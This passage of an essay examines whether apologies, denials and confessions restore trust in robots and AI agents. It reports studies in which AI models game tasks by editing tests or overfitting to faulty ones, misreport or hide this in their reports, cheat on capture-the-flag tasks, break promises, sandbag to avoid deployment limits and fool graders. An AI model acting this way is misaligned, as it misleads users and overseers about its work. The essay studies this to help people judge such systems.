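Most participants in the trust experiments were students, and they judged strangers, usually once and within minutes of the accusation. Repairing trust may work differently in longer relationships. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which admitting the offence restored cooperation better than denying it after a short series of dealings, but worse after a long one. Anger and hurt may also matter more outside the laboratory. *Denial and Empathy* (2019) notes that research on repairing trust has mostly ignored emotion, although violations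 regularly involve it.

A more basic problem with using these results as advice is that nearly all the experiments measure whether trust went up, and a response can raise trust in someone who doesn't deserve it. In the first interview study, students who heard the applicant deny dishonesty had the same hearsay about the same tax return as students who heard an apology. The 1.66-point difference in their ratings of the applicant's integrity came entirely from what the applicant said, and a guilty applicant could have given the same denial as an innocent one.

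The money game comes closer to showing when trust was justified, because the partner returned $9 in every round from the third onwards. A participant who kept her $6 in those rounds gave up $3 each time. In hindsight she trusted the partner too little, but she couldn't see the script, and the partner may have lied to her twice.

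## What restores trust in robots and AI systems: the experiments

People may react differently when a machine fails them than when a person does. Researchers have therefore repeated much of the work on apologies and denials with robots and chatbots, and have also studied how far trust falls after a failure.

### How far trust falls after a machine fails

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give up on an automated system after seeing it make a mistake, while still relying on a person who makes similar mistakes. A common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a machine's mistake disappoints them more. Kox and colleagues cite several studies in which trust fell more steeply after failures by machine-like partners, and others in which people initially trusted humans and machines equally or overestimated the human instead.

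The pattern may reverse for integrity. In another experiment that Kox and colleagues cite, people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, but a human more harshly than a robot for a failure of integrity or benevolence. They also describe experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues, who concluded that people mostly judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. Both versions of the delivery program produce wrong dates, so a user who judged only by results would lower her trust about equally after each, probably too much after the holiday mistake and too little after the edited tests.

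The timing of an error also matters. For *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to watch an AI system classify 14 images. Participants played either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. In most groups the system wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or in between. In the other groups it made no mistakes.

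Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. Trust was lowest after a severe mistake at the end, averaging 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a mild mistake in the same place. The differences were statistically clear only in the military version. Some participants who saw an early mistake said that the correct answers afterwards had won them over.

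The system got 13 of 14 images right wherever the mistake fell, so the mistake's position was hardly a reason to trust the system more or less. A late error would matter more if the system were getting worse, but one error can't establish that. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this bias by arranging for a session to end well. Earlier robot studies differ on the direction of the effect. In one, failures at the end of a task reduced trust the most, while in another, severe errors at the start did.

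### A robot that breaks its promise

Kim and colleagues found that an apology worked better for an accountant accused of incompetence and a denial for one accused of dishonesty. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, tested whether the same is true of a robot. They had 82 people, mostly students, play a game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Each player shot asteroids on a tablet for ten one-minute rounds. Occasionally a player received a power-up that could either blast every asteroid on the screen or immobilise the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds.

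Before the third round, Echo promised not to immobilise the participant, but during the round it did. For half of the participants, it then said it had hit the wrong button, which made the violation look like a failure of competence. For the other half, it celebrated with "Yes! You're immobilized!", which made the violation look like a failure of integrity. After the round, Echo either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied having pushed the button.

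In the next round, the participant received a power-up and could retaliate by using it to immobilise Echo. This was usually a poor move, since participants earned an average of 58 points from the power-up when they immobilised Echo and 90 when they blasted the asteroids. After the game, participants also rated their trust in Echo on a seven-point scale.

| Echo's reaction | Echo's later statement | Participants who immobilised Echo at the first chance | Stated trust |
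|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong button" | Apology | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3.54 |
| "Wrong button" | Denial | 6 of 21 (29%) | 2.73 |
| Celebration | Apology | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2.88 |
| Celebration | Denial | 12 of 20 (60%) | slightly above 2.88 |

The ratings partly match the findings about the accountant. Participants trusted Echo more when it apologised for a mistake than when it denied one. After the celebration, the denial led to slightly more trust than the apology, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

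Participants' behavior in the game suggests the opposite. After the celebration, they retaliated twice as much in response to a denial as to an apology, although with 20 people in each group the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was an immediate, visceral response, whereas the ratings came after ten rounds and some reflection. By the second and third power-ups, participants who had seen the celebration no longer retaliated significantly more than those who had heard about the wrong button.

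The retaliation is a reason to doubt that denial works for a machine when people have watched it break the rule. Echo's opponents had seen it act and heard it cheer, while the students judging the accountant had only hearsay. But retaliation isn't quite the same as distrust, since someone may take revenge on a partner she would still rely on, or immobilise an opponent because she thinks it will help her win.

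Echo did the same thing to every participant, but those who received an apology trusted it more if it had said it pressed the wrong button (3.54) than if it had celebrated (2.88). A designer could therefore gain trust by programming a robot to pass off deliberate violations as mistakes, which Sebo and colleagues warn against. A coding agent might gain trust in the same way by saying it had confused two files.

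### Harm by mistake and harm by choice

Researchers took longer to study robots that harm people's interests on purpose. Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted that robot studies had not explicitly examined violations of benevolence, such as a robot undermining one teammate to serve another. The 2025 experiment by Kox and colleagues comes closest to comparing an ordinary error with gaming, because it held the harm constant and varied only the reason for it.

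In the experiment, 44 students each carried out two virtual missions in which they searched an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible, following a partner who could detect explosives. Half of the students followed a four-legged robot, and the other half followed a human soldier. Partway through each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead.

The partner explained itself soon afterwards. On one mission, it said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time, and that it knew this had exposed the student to danger. Students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity three times, on a scale from 1 to 5.

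| Reason given | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Before any explanation, the students took the explosion mainly as a sign of poor ability. When they heard that it resulted from an error, their ratings for benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, and ability partly recovered. When they heard that it resulted from a choice, ability also recovered somewhat, but integrity hardly changed and benevolence fell further. Kox and colleagues had expected admitting a sensor failure to do little for perceived ability, but it helped at least as much as claiming to have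 acted deliberately.

The pattern was the same for the human soldier and the robot, which an experimenter secretly controlled, so this experiment found neither algorithm aversion nor greater tolerance of a machine's choices. Kox and colleagues say this is probably because both partners were virtual figures with little opportunity to interact.

The two explanations differed in more than the reason, which makes it harder to attribute the results to the reason alone. Only the error message included the words "I failed to advise you correctly", which the researchers think may have worked as an apology. In that message the partner also blamed a sensor, which some students seem to have regarded as separate from the partner, even when the partner was a robot. The students liked the partner less after the choice, but they weren't significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

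Choosing the fast route resembles gaming because the partner put one measurable goal ahead of something else the student wanted. But speed was one of the mission's goals, and the partner openly explained the trade-off. A partner that gamed the mission might have reported an area as searched without entering it. Students would presumably have reacted more strongly to that, but nobody tested it.

Other experiments support the distinction between the two kinds of violation. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a robot's integrity violations mainly reduced people's trust in its morals, while its competence violations reduced trust in its performance. A failure that goes unexplained may well reduce both kinds of trust.

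### Repeated failures and the dispute over denial

An apology may restore trust once but not after repeated mistakes. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. After each one, the robot apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better, depending on the group. By the third mistake, none of these responses fully restored trust. Apologies, explanations and promises were about equally effective, and denials were consistently the least effective.

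Some of this loss of force is reasonable. A robot's promise not to repeat a mistake is weaker evidence after it has broken that promise twice, and three mistakes would lower a sensible person's estimate of its ability whatever it said. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experiment may also have left too little time between mistakes for trust to recover.

Even after a first failure, what a robot says seems to restore little trust on average. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis of 22 robot studies with 3,763 participants. Each study included a group that received no attempt at repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was so small that Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful".

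The average may hide larger effects in particular situations. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) suggests that a response's success could depend on its timing, the type and severity of the violation, the number of earlier violations, how humanlike the robot seems, and people's attitudes towards robots.

Results for denial conflict the most. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a robot's denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation did, whether the violation concerned competence or integrity. But *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that a robot repaired trust whether it denied a mistake, justified it or promised to improve. Kox and colleagues found disagreement in earlier research about whether denial works better than apology after an integrity violation.

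One possible reason is that some denials are easier to believe than others. Echo denied something its opponent had just watched it do. A delivery robot that blames a wrong room number may be telling the truth, and the person hearing it usually can't check.

### Working again compared with explaining

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of how a robot's words and its later performance affect trust. Participants imagined working in a hospital that uses robots to deliver medicine. In each of 60 trials, they could send a robot on its own or steer it by hand. Robots sent on their own succeeded 75% of the time. After each failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a longer one that described a fix, an apology with a promise, or a denial that blamed something else.

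The researchers used a hidden Markov model to analyse the choices of 16 participants. In their model, trust is either high or low and can't be observed directly, so they estimated from the participants' behaviour how likely each event was to change it. The table gives these estimates.

| Event | Low trust becomes high | High trust stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 21% | 100% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 10% | 74% |
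| Failure, then apology and promise | 4% | 67% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0% | 83% |
| Failure, then denial | 0% | 88% |
| Participant steers by hand | 0% | 14% |

A successful delivery was about twice as likely to restore trust as the best message. Denial was the best message for keeping trust that was already high, but it didn't help restore trust once someone had lost it. Every failure came with a message, so the experiment can't show whether any message was better than silence.

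Recovery through performance is still slow. If each success restores low trust with probability 0.21, the probability that trust has returned after n successes in a row is:

P = 1 − 0.79ⁿ

With a 21% chance of regaining trust after each success, the chance of having regained it is about 51% after three successes and 91% after ten. Recovery would take more trials than that, because participants with low trust sent the robot out on only about half of the trials, and it succeeded on three quarters of those. The chance of regaining trust through a success on any one trial was therefore about 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.21, or 8%. Steering by hand never restored trust in this model, since it taught participants nothing about how the robot performed by itself.

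The scoring rules also make it possible to ask whether participants should have trusted the robot. They earned 50 points when it succeeded alone, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for steering by hand. On average, sending the robot out alone was worth:

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

That is 17.5 points less than steering by hand. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match it. Steering took more effort, which the score didn't count, but for anyone trying to earn points, low trust was the right response. A convincing denial helped keep participants using the robot, which earned them fewer points.

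Actions other than routine success can also repair trust. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly let people down in a joint task, and compensation restored more trust than the other responses. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) cites a robot study in which showing people that the system had improved raised their trust above its original level.

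These results may not apply to gaming, because a successful delivery is much easier to recognise than an honest pass.

### An explanation given at the time

An explanation can help more when the machine had a good reason for what it did. Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the player called for help with a fire, and the robot didn't come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone else leave the building. Half of the players received only the message "I'm busy", while the others were told the reason.

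The players regularly rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10. The refusal damaged trust almost equally in both groups. Trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 without the explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.21 without the explanation and to 7.89 with it. The explanation's benefit took time to appear, perhaps because players were annoyed at first and thought about the reason later.

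A longer questionnaire, completed before and after the game, gives weaker evidence that the explanation helped. The score fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. These falls are almost the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the fall without the explanation was statistically significant.

The explanation worked by giving players a reason to think the robot still shared their goals. Webb and colleagues describe a related experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot didn't follow a person's directions. People regained the most trust when the robot blamed outside circumstances and the least when it admitted a failure of integrity. If the delivery-date agent really had followed an old comment in the test file, explaining this promptly could correct the user's mistaken suspicion. But an honest explanation would give her little comfort if the agent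 was only trying to make the tests pass.

### Chatbots that apologise or correct themselves

Language models often apologise, but the best evidence about which apologies people prefer doesn't show whether trust returns. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking, invented a research citation, or suggested nursing and teaching to a woman who turned out to be interested in engineering. Participants repeatedly chose between two of three apologies. One only said sorry, one explained the cause of the error, and one expressed sympathy for its effects.

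Participants preferred the explanatory apology overall and for the wrong booking time. For the biased career advice they preferred the sympathetic one, partly because some of them heard the explanation, which mentioned the chatbot's training data, as an excuse. They had no clear favourite for the invented citation. Every apology came with a successful correction, so the experiment compared styles of apology but didn't compare apologising with staying silent.

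The type of error affected expected reliability more clearly. Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong booking time than after the biased advice or the invented citation. Inventing a source can be a form of gaming if a model detects that it has no source and supplies one that looks right anyway. But the chatbot in this experiment explained that it generated text from patterns without checking it, so the invention looks more like a limit of its ability than gaming.

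In an experiment by Sen and Lee, 120 people chatted with "Drew", a friendly chatbot that told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew itself, a web page or a second chatbot called "Dr. Kerry" corrected the claim.

All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally. But Drew's average rating for trustworthiness was 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did. Expertise ratings followed the same pattern, and the differences were moderately large, at about 0.6 standard deviations. Participants who felt more connected to Drew changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew made the correction.

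Sen and Lee found that people thought better of a chatbot that corrected itself than of one corrected by something else. They conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because they didn't measure trust before the error or include a group in which Drew made no error.

Some participants took the correction as a sign of honesty, but the researchers had scripted both Drew's mistake and its correction. The same inference may be fair when a person volunteers an embarrassing fact. Sen and Lee also cite an experiment in which people considered agents that corrected their errors more capable than agents that made none. A developer could exploit this by having a chatbot make small mistakes and then correct them.

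### The missing experiment

None of these experiments showed people a language model that knowingly gamed a task. The scouting partner's risky route, Echo's broken promise and the invented citation each share something with gaming, but lack much of what makes gaming hard to judge.

People in the experiments knew about the failure immediately: they saw an explosion or a frozen spaceship, or learned at once that a delivery had failed. When an AI system games its instructions, people may not notice for weeks. Participants also usually learned the cause from the machine itself and had little way to check its explanation.

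The machine's apparent motive also differs. Kox and colleagues note that many earlier studies of integrity made robots selfish, for example by having them pursue money or break promises to cooperate. A coding agent that edits tests keeps nothing for itself, so people may blame someone else, such as the developer who trained it or the person who wrote the instructions. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether chatbots are responsible for their actions, about 39% of the explanations described them as programmed code that can't act by itself, and about 31% pointed to the humans behind them.

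An experiment closer to this case would give people a coding agent that reports forty passing tests. Some participants would then discover that the agent had made an honest but faulty fix, and others that it had edited the test file. The code would produce the same number of wrong dates in both cases. The agent would apologise, deny, explain or say nothing, and participants would decide how much of their payment to spend on checking its next job. If the agents that gamed the first job also gamed later ones more often, the researchers could see whether a response led people to check the agents more likely to game their work or just to check less.

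## What a model's apology, denial or confession is worth

If the user confronts the delivery-date agent with the edited tests, it will probably apologise at once. It may also promise to leave test files alone, explain why it changed this one, or deny doing anything wrong. The experiments show that messages like these can change how much people trust a system. The user also needs to know which of them help her predict how the agent will behave on its next job.

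### A test for repair signals

A repair signal should raise trust only if it is more probable when the fault has been mended than when it hasn't. The likelihood ratio measures this:

ratio = P(signal | mended) / P(signal | not mended)

A ratio above 1 is a reason to trust the model more, a ratio below 1 is a reason to trust it less, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave trust unchanged.

Suppose the developer has updated the model since the incident, and the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the update fixed the fault. The agent will stop gaming jobs like hers if the fault is fixed, but will keep gaming 30% of them if it isn't, so she should expect gaming on 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% of such jobs. She shows the updated agent the old request and the project's files, and asks what went wrong.

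The agent says it is sorry. If it would do so 95% of the time whether or not the update had worked, the likelihood ratio is 95/95 = 1, and she should still expect gaming on 24% of jobs, even if the apology makes her feel better.

Now suppose that, before she mentions the test file, the agent reports that it changed three expected dates to match the broken program and that the bug is still there. She can check both statements. If a fixed model makes such a specific admission 60% of the time and an unfixed one 15% of the time, the ratio is 60/15 = 4. Her odds that the model is fixed rise from 1 to 4 to even, and the rate of gaming she expects falls to 15%, which is still ten times the 1.5% she expected before the incident.

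The table adds two other responses. All the figures are illustrative.

| Response | If mended | If not mended | Ratio | Probability that the fault is mended | Expected gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 95% | 95% | 1 | 20% | 24% |
| Specific, checkable admission | 60% | 15% | 4 | 50% | 15% |
| No such admission | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 11% | 27% |
| Denial that the file changed | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% | 28% |

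The ratio of 4 depends on how she asks. Once she has pasted the changed dates into the conversation, either kind of model will probably agree that they changed, so the ratio falls towards 1. A second admission in the same conversation also adds little evidence, because the model is continuing from the first.

The test conflicts most clearly with what persuades listeners in the case of denial. In the job-interview experiment, denying dishonesty earned the accountant more trust than apologising for it, though the students couldn't tell whether the denial was true. The user looking at the changed file knows the model's denial is false. Her trust should fall, because a false denial is more likely to come from a model that still misdescribes its work. While the facts are unclear, a denial deserves some weight, but only to the extent that innocent agents deny more often than guilty ones.

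Training could widen this gap. Developers who train a model on users' ratings reward replies that reassure users, whether or not the replies are true. A reply that corrected models once gave four times as often as uncorrected ones would lose its value as evidence as uncorrected models learned to give it too.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it requires no sacrifice and commits nobody to anything. A costly signal requires a sacrifice that a trustworthy party is more willing to make than an untrustworthy one.

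Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, apply this idea to firms. In their model a firm is either good or bad, and a customer who has had a bad experience can't tell whether the firm or bad luck was responsible. The firm apologises if:

π × [F(b₁) − F(b₀)] > κ

Here κ is the cost of apologising and π is the profit from keeping the customer. The customer's belief that the firm is good is b₁ if it apologises and b₀ if it doesn't, and F gives the probability that she stays at each level of belief. If κ is close to zero, good and bad firms both apologise and the customer learns nothing from the apology.

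An apology that costs money distinguishes good firms from bad ones only if good firms can apologise at lower cost, gain more from keeping the customer, or fail in different circumstances. Otherwise, both kinds of firm might pay. Suppose a $5 coupon would persuade a customer to stay. A good firm will offer it if it expects to earn another $20 from her, but a bad firm won't if it expects to earn only $3 more before she discovers its faults and leaves.

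The researchers tested the theory on 1.5 million Uber riders in 2017. Riders entered the experiment after an unusually late trip, generally one that arrived at least 10 to 15 minutes later than the app first estimated. An hour later, Uber emailed some of them an apology, some a $5 coupon and some both, while a control group received nothing. In one version of the apology, Uber expressed regret for the delay. In another it accepted fault for the bad estimate, and in a third it said it was working hard to do better.

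In the main analysis, an apology without a coupon had no clear effect on riders' spending over the next week. After 12 weeks, riders who had received one were taking slightly fewer trips than the control group. A coupon raised first-week spending by about 1.5%, even after subtracting its cost, and adding an apology made little difference. Among riders who had more late trips, a second apology with a coupon had no clear effect and a third reduced spending. Halperin and colleagues suggest that an apology acts as a promise, which the next late trip breaks.

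The apologies may have had little effect partly because riders opened only about 30% of the emails. But a separate experiment at Via, another ride-sharing company, also found that a coupon worked after a bad ride and a plain apology didn't. In an experiment on an auction website, however, plain apologies improved customers' ratings of a seller more than money did. Changing a rating takes a customer almost no money or effort, and the seller offered the money in exchange for the change, which may have looked like a bribe.

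The Uber result is good evidence about what keeps customers, but it doesn't show that a coupon was a good reason to trust Uber. Uber assigned the coupons at random, so riders who received one were no more likely to arrive on time on their next trip than riders who didn't, and the coupon's likelihood ratio for punctuality within the experiment was 1. Riders couldn't have known this, and outside an experiment, a company that compensates customers for its failures may have more reason to prevent them.

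A model gives up nothing when it apologizes and loses no profit if the user leaves. Its messages are therefore what game theorists call "cheap talk", but they can still be informative when the listener can check them. This is why the specific admission could have a ratio of 4 even though the agent sacrificed nothing to make it.

### Apologies and promises

Chatbots apologise so readily that an apology is poor evidence that anything went wrong, let alone that it has been fixed. Ashktorab and colleagues note that chatbots apologise for refusing requests, and sometimes for being a language model. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a user reproaching ChatGPT for urging her company to hire a giraffe as chief executive. No such conversation had taken place, but ChatGPT apologised for the advice anyway.

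Training can also make a model sound contrite without changing its behavior. Africa and Pfau (2026) observe in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* that current models act embarrassed when someone calls them out, then do the same thing again. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but there is experimental evidence of a similar gap between what models say and what they do.

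In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) first asked seven models what they would do in work dilemmas, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped so that the results looked clean. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 of its dilemmas. In the 100 dilemmas where the researchers asked it to imagine having human impulses, it gave moral reasons for 88 of its refusals.

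The models then wrote small programs. Each task came with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass them all. In one task, the specification for a palindrome checker said to ignore punctuation, but a test required the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, each time by rewriting its program to satisfy the faulty test. Kimi K3 cheated in 83, and two Claude models never cheated. All four had earlier rejected every shortcut, so what the models said about shortcuts did not predict which ones would take them.

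A promise to behave also may not outlast the conversation. Making it doesn't change the model's weights, and a new session starts without it unless the user or the software carries it over. If the user copies the promise into the project's instructions, it becomes just another instruction, and she might as well write a clear one herself. Ozer and Nti ran 280 more attempts after telling the agents that the specification took priority over any contradictory test and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome, and no agent cheated. This suggests that much of the original cheating depended on unclear priorities. Ozer and Nti had originally told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

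Models can break a promise within a single exchange, too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, put nine models into games such as deciding how many fish to take from a shared lake. Each model saw a public announcement from every player, including itself, and then chose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and most of them usually did so without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had written the announcements, not the models.

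In a second study from the same group, *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents planned privately, made their own announcements and then acted. When they broke their word, their private plans usually already included doing so. The same model could keep its word every time in one game and break it almost every time in another. Because these games reward broken promises, they can't show how often a coding agent would break one, but the results suggest that a promise kept in one setting is weak evidence that the model will keep one in another.

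### Reports, explanations and denials

An agent usually gives its first account of a job before anyone suspects it of gaming. Ozer and Nti had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, grade the reports from 467 attempts in which an agent had cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the cheating agents, but the graders did not see which model had written a report. In 97% of the attempts, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test contradicted the specification, but it explained this clearly to the user in only 30% of the reports.

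| Model | Attempts with cheating, of 120 | Reports that explained the conflict clearly | Reports that misrepresented the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 15% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 13% |

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 honest attempts, or 99%, compared with the 30% for cheating attempts. A clear report is therefore about 3.3 times as likely after honest work as after cheating, while a report that omits the conflict is about 80 times more likely after cheating. These ratios are rough because they compare two models' honest work with five other models' cheating and use slightly different measures of disclosure. They also vary by model. Kimi K3 explained the conflict in most of its cheating attempts, so a clear report from it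 is little evidence of honest work, though the user can still learn from the report what to fix.

Some of the other reports disclosed the cheating in words a busy reader would miss. They called the special case a "calibration expectation" or a "compatibility value", or described an edit to the test file as a bug fix. After such an edit, the statement that all tests pass is literally true.

Explanations of this kind are worth checking, but the user shouldn't accept them as diagnoses. When Anthropic first explained its 2026 security incidents, it relied on what Claude said it believed, and had to correct itself. If the delivery-date agent blames an old comment in the test file, the user will learn far more by repeating the task without the comment than by getting more detail from the agent.

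Excuses may count against an agent. In the dilemmas posed by Ozer and Nti, answers in which the model chose a shortcut contained an average of 3.23 kinds of excuse known from research on human offenders, such as blaming circumstances or claiming necessity, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. The models were imagining human impulses, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary work.

In a July 2026 study, AISI tested what happens when someone asks a model directly. Five models worked on capture-the-flag tasks with set limits, and all five sometimes cheated, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the machine they were running on. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

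When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Constantin summarises this as most of them refusing to admit any wrongdoing, which is fair if it means that they usually didn't call the cheating wrong, but AISI doesn't report that most models denied the acts themselves. Models that acknowledged an action often called it allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding.

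A "no" from such a model is still worth something. Suppose the user puts the chance that her agent gamed a job at 23%, the agent admits gaming half the time when she asks, and an honest agent never confesses falsely. After a "no", the probability is:

(0.23 × 0.5) / (0.23 × 0.5 + 0.77 × 1) ≈ 13%

She would learn much more by opening the test file.

If she catches the agent in a false denial, she should distrust its other reports on similar work, but she need not conclude that it lies about everything. Africa and Pfau trained mid-sized models on their own plausible but false arguments about who had written a blog post. This usually had the same effect on unrelated honesty tests as training on true arguments.

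### Training a model to confess

Developers can try to make self-reports more reliable. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, when a system message requests one. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubtful judgements. During training, the confession earns a separate reward based only on its honesty, and admissions in it do not reduce the reward for the main answer.

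This approach reverses the logic of costly signals by making it easy to tell the truth. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard coding task on which a model has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so gaming earns more reward on average. Even if the model could also fool the confession's grader half the time, an honest confession is the better choice as long as that grader accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the model can point to the trick it used.

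Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model both misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well, so the proportion of misbehaviour it failed to confess is higher. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of the 12 evaluations, and gives a breakdown for five tests of hallucination, meaning invented facts:

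| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Invented something | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Invented nothing | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The figures leave 4.7% of cases unaccounted for. They imply these error rates:

- missed confessions: 2.9 / (39.2 + 2.9) ≈ 7% of the answers with inventions
- false confessions: 11.0 / (11.0 + 42.2) ≈ 21% of the answers without them

A confession therefore multiplied the odds that the model had invented something by about 4.5, and a report without one divided them by about 11. If the same rates held for edited tests, a report with no confession would lower the user's estimate from 23% to under 3%, whereas the simple "no" lowered it to 13%. The rates may not hold, because inventing facts and editing tests are different behaviours.

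Almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions should therefore reveal gaming better than they reveal ordinary errors. An agent that edited the tests could report the edit, but one that misunderstood public holidays wouldn't know it had a mistake to report.

A model may also admit an act but leave out the reason. In one test, researchers told the model that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, to see whether it would deliberately answer badly. After training, its confessions on this test seemed to get worse. Barak and colleagues found that it mostly admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it did this to stay under the limit. They add that a model might answer people's questions honestly but reveal nothing about problems people didn't know to ask about.

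In most of their other tests, training made the model more likely to admit outright that it had broken an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. That may be a gain in thoroughness more than in honesty, because the tests gave the model little reason to lie in its confession. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, a model that lied about its hidden objective when questioned. Detecting such objectives through questioning had an F1 score of 0 before the model was trained to self-report and 0.98 out of 1 afterwards. The training conversations include lies for the model to confess, and Chaurasia, Tan and Li note in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that this method leads models to make more factual mistakes on similar questions.

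A model that confesses reliably may still game its tasks as often as before. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a model had to write letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a grader that was bad at counting judged the result. The model learned to put a false word count after each sentence, which fooled the grader more and more often. Over the same training, the model also confessed more often when it had missed the counts, eventually doing so nearly 100% of the time. OpenAI states that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

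The user therefore has to establish whether the ratio of 4 in the first example holds for a particular model, by seeing whether versions that admit gaming go on to game less. For a model trained like OpenAI's, a confession could be excellent evidence of what happened but have a ratio near 1 as evidence that the fault is fixed. Such a confession should make her more willing to rely on the agent's next confession and less worried about the jobs it reports as clean, without making her expect less gaming.

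### Whether a model can apologise at all

Some philosophers would object to calling any of these messages an apology. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that an apology for serious wrongdoing requires both parties to recognise each other as moral agents, and the one apologising to be able to change its behaviour intentionally. On this view, chatbots can't make the plans or sustain the relationships that moral agency demands. The paper compares them to a person who apologises whether or not she believes she has done wrong, and whose words could not bring about moral repair.

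The philosopher Nick Smith describes an ideal he calls the full or "categorical" apology, which has twelve typical features, as Ashktorab and colleagues summarise it. A model can produce text that has some of these features, such as setting out the facts, naming the harm and reaching the person who suffered it. But a categorical apology also comes from someone who has the standing to accept blame, sincerely intends to apologise, feels sorrow or guilt, and commits to reform. A model may meet none of these conditions. Smith treats the list as a benchmark, so an apology that lacks some features can still have some value.

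Ashktorab and colleagues avoid the dispute by studying "quasi-apologies", words that would be an apology if a person said them sincerely. *AI Apology* (2024), a research review, notes that people have mixed beliefs about whether machines can reason morally, and that some researchers are trying to build systems that could. If they succeeded, the objection would be weaker.

The objection matters for ethics and also for whether an apology is evidence of future conduct. A person's remorse is some reason to expect better conduct, because someone who feels guilty has a motive to change and may find a false apology uncomfortable. If a model feels nothing and suffers no consequences, its apology can't support the same inference.

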